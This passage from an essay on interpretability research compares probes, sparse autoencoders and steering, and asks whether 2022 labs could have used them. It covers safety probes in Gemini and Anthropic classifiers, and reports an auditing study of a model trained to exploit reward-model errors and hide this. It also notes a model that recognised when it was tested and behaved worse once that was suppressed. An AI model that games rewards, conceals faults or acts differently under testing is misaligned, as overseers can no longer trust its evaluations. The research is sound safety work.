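Two methods available in 2019 were best at detecting concepts, but a classifier that only counted words did almost as well, so most of these concepts were easy to recognize from the text. For steering, every method in the table did far worse than an ordinary instruction in the prompt, and the probe's direction did worse than the autoencoder's. A direction that identifies a concept well may therefore be poor at producing it.

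In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor feature descriptions had limited the autoencoders. When they matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, steering with those features worked almost as well as a common form of fine-tuning, though not as well as prompting. Their procedure needs labeled data, so it gives up part of the autoencoder's advantage over a probe.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers on a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters to detect whether a user intended harm. They used 4,046 training prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, including harmful requests disguised in ways that had not appeared in training. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on this second set. Probes limited to about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones, although the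 team had expected the opposite.

The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in their data. One of its most useful features for separating the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realized that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected the data before training the final probes, which might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks too. Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders, and moved their own effort elsewhere.

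In a reply to the report, Anthropic researcher Sam Marks objected to part of this conclusion, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder might not make classifiers generalize better, so the test could not show whether autoencoders describe a model's concepts well. After a growing number of negative results on practical tasks, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) addressed that question using synthetic data with known true features.

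The probe's success matters more for 2022 than the autoencoder's failure. Stanislav Fort's probe at Anthropic had reached 0.94 with only ten harmful examples, and the company's harm data included tens of thousands of comparisons. The two tests used different prompts and models, so a larger training set might not have closed the gap, but Anthropic had enough data to test this. Running 4,046 prompts of 200 tokens each through a model the size of GPT-3 takes about 0.003 petaflop/s-days, a tiny fraction of the compute used in InstructGPT's RLHF run.

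### What needed new inventions

In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. To steer the model with a feature, the team fixed the feature's value and added back the part of the activation that the autoencoder could not reconstruct. Suppose an activation vector is (3.2, 1), its reconstruction is (3, 1), and a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge supplies the 3. Raising that feature to 30 gives (30, 1), and adding back the unreconstructed (0.2, 0) gives (30.2, 1). When the researchers set the real feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

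Jørgensen and Hansen trace sparse autoencoders to 2011, so the mathematics already existed in 2022. But laboratories then lacked evidence that the method would find readable features in a transformer, and Bricken and colleagues supplied it in 2023. Laboratories in 2022 also lacked language models good enough to help label millions of features, and the experience needed to train autoencoders that large.

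Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, also required training a related type of network to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers from sparse features. This let the team follow a computation through the MLP layers, which Elhage and colleagues had left out in 2021. They still held the attention patterns fixed, as in the 2021 analysis. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features, and reported that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. In November 2025, the introduction to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where the team publishes its research, still read "nobody really knows how they work internally".

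The third case is the most relevant to an RLHF team. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal this. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

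The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success does not show how much the autoencoder contributed. Anthropic or OpenAI could have organized a similar exercise in 2022 with probes, top examples and data searches. It would have given them a record of how often a tool reveals a deliberately hidden fault, which no laboratory had then.

### Uses near production

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which can help predict how training data will change a model's character. For a trait such as flattery, a language model writes some instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The researchers average the studied model's activations over its responses under each kind of instruction, and the difference between the two averages is the vector. They can then compare each response in a training set with the one the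 model would have given on its own. If the training response lies much further along the vector, it is likely to teach the trait. In tests on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this comparison predicted which datasets would change a model's character. Adding the vector during training also limited the change.

OpenAI could have tried something similar once it had an early InstructGPT. It could have asked the model to answer the same questions with and without hedging, then used the difference to rank the responses that labelers had compared. If every prompt had nine responses of 1,000 tokens, scoring them all with a 175-billion-parameter model would have taken about 1.2 petaflop/s-days. But before 2025, no published evidence showed that such a ranking would predict the effects of training.

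Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with an example of checkpoint testing. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic found that the model often recognized when it was being tested. Its interpretability team suppressed activations linked to this recognition, and the model behaved somewhat worse in some of the tests. This helped show how much the model's good test results depended on recognizing the test.

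The most developed use of probes is as run-time filters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research that informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a probe for most requests and the language model for the 8% with the least conclusive probe scores produced fewer errors than using either alone.

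The main difficulty was long inputs. Suppose that a probe gives each token a score, with positive numbers meaning harmful. If 10 tokens in a 1,000-token request score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.94 and the request passes. Taking the highest single score would catch it, but would also reject a harmless request with one odd token. A compromise is to average over a short window of *M* tokens and take the highest result:

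$$\text{score} = \max_t\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} u\cdot x_{t-k}$$

Here *u* is the probe's direction and *x* is the activation at each token. With a ten-token window, the harmful passage scores 5 if its tokens are together, and the single odd token scores only −0.4. Google's version also gives some tokens more weight than others. Even the improved probes did little against attackers who adapted to them.

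*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) combined a linear probe with a separate language model that reads the conversation. The probe screens every conversation, and only suspicious ones go to a second stage that uses both. The system flagged 0.05% of conversations when the team ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything. It needed less than a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design in which a language model read every conversation.

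This also helps answer whether activations add anything to a classifier that reads only text, which Fort's 2022 experiment left open. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the text classifier seemed to catch different cases, so combining them was more robust than using either alone. Cunningham's coauthors include Jan Leike, who had worked on InstructGPT, and Jared Kaplan, who had worked on Anthropic's first assistant.

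### Would anyone in 2022 have trusted these methods?

Even if a method would have worked, engineers did not necessarily have grounds to rely on it. Smith and colleagues were specialists with years of additional research behind them, and they were still surprised by how well a linear probe did in 2025. An engineer in 2022 knew mainly that probes can memorize labels and that models may not use the information that probes find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes decodability as a "relatively coarse-grained, correlational" kind of claim.

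Their surprise also supports a different explanation, that the delay came mostly from choice and staffing. The experiment required few resources, and apparently few people had thought it worth doing. Turner was an independent researcher when he developed his steering method, so the work did not require a large laboratory. OpenAI had few people working on interpretability by 2022, but Anthropic had the specialists and the software, and most of a year to use them before it released Claude.

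This reading is most convincing for run-time filters, which only have to keep working on new requests. Anthropic could have measured how well a probe worked on new requests before releasing Claude, but it had less need for such a filter then than it does now. Google and Anthropic adopted probes when their models could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons, and when it had become expensive to have a second large model read every conversation. In 2022, OpenAI's small moderation classifier was already cheap to run.

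A shortage of researchers is a weaker explanation for the absence of activation steering. Prompting beat steering in the LLaMA experiment and by a wide margin in *AxBench*, so more researchers would probably not have made steering a better product. The later evidence on checking honesty is still too limited to blame the laboratories for waiting. Li and colleagues improved truthfulness on one benchmark, but no experiment here established that an RLHF team could use a probe to detect when a long answer contradicted what the model represented as true.
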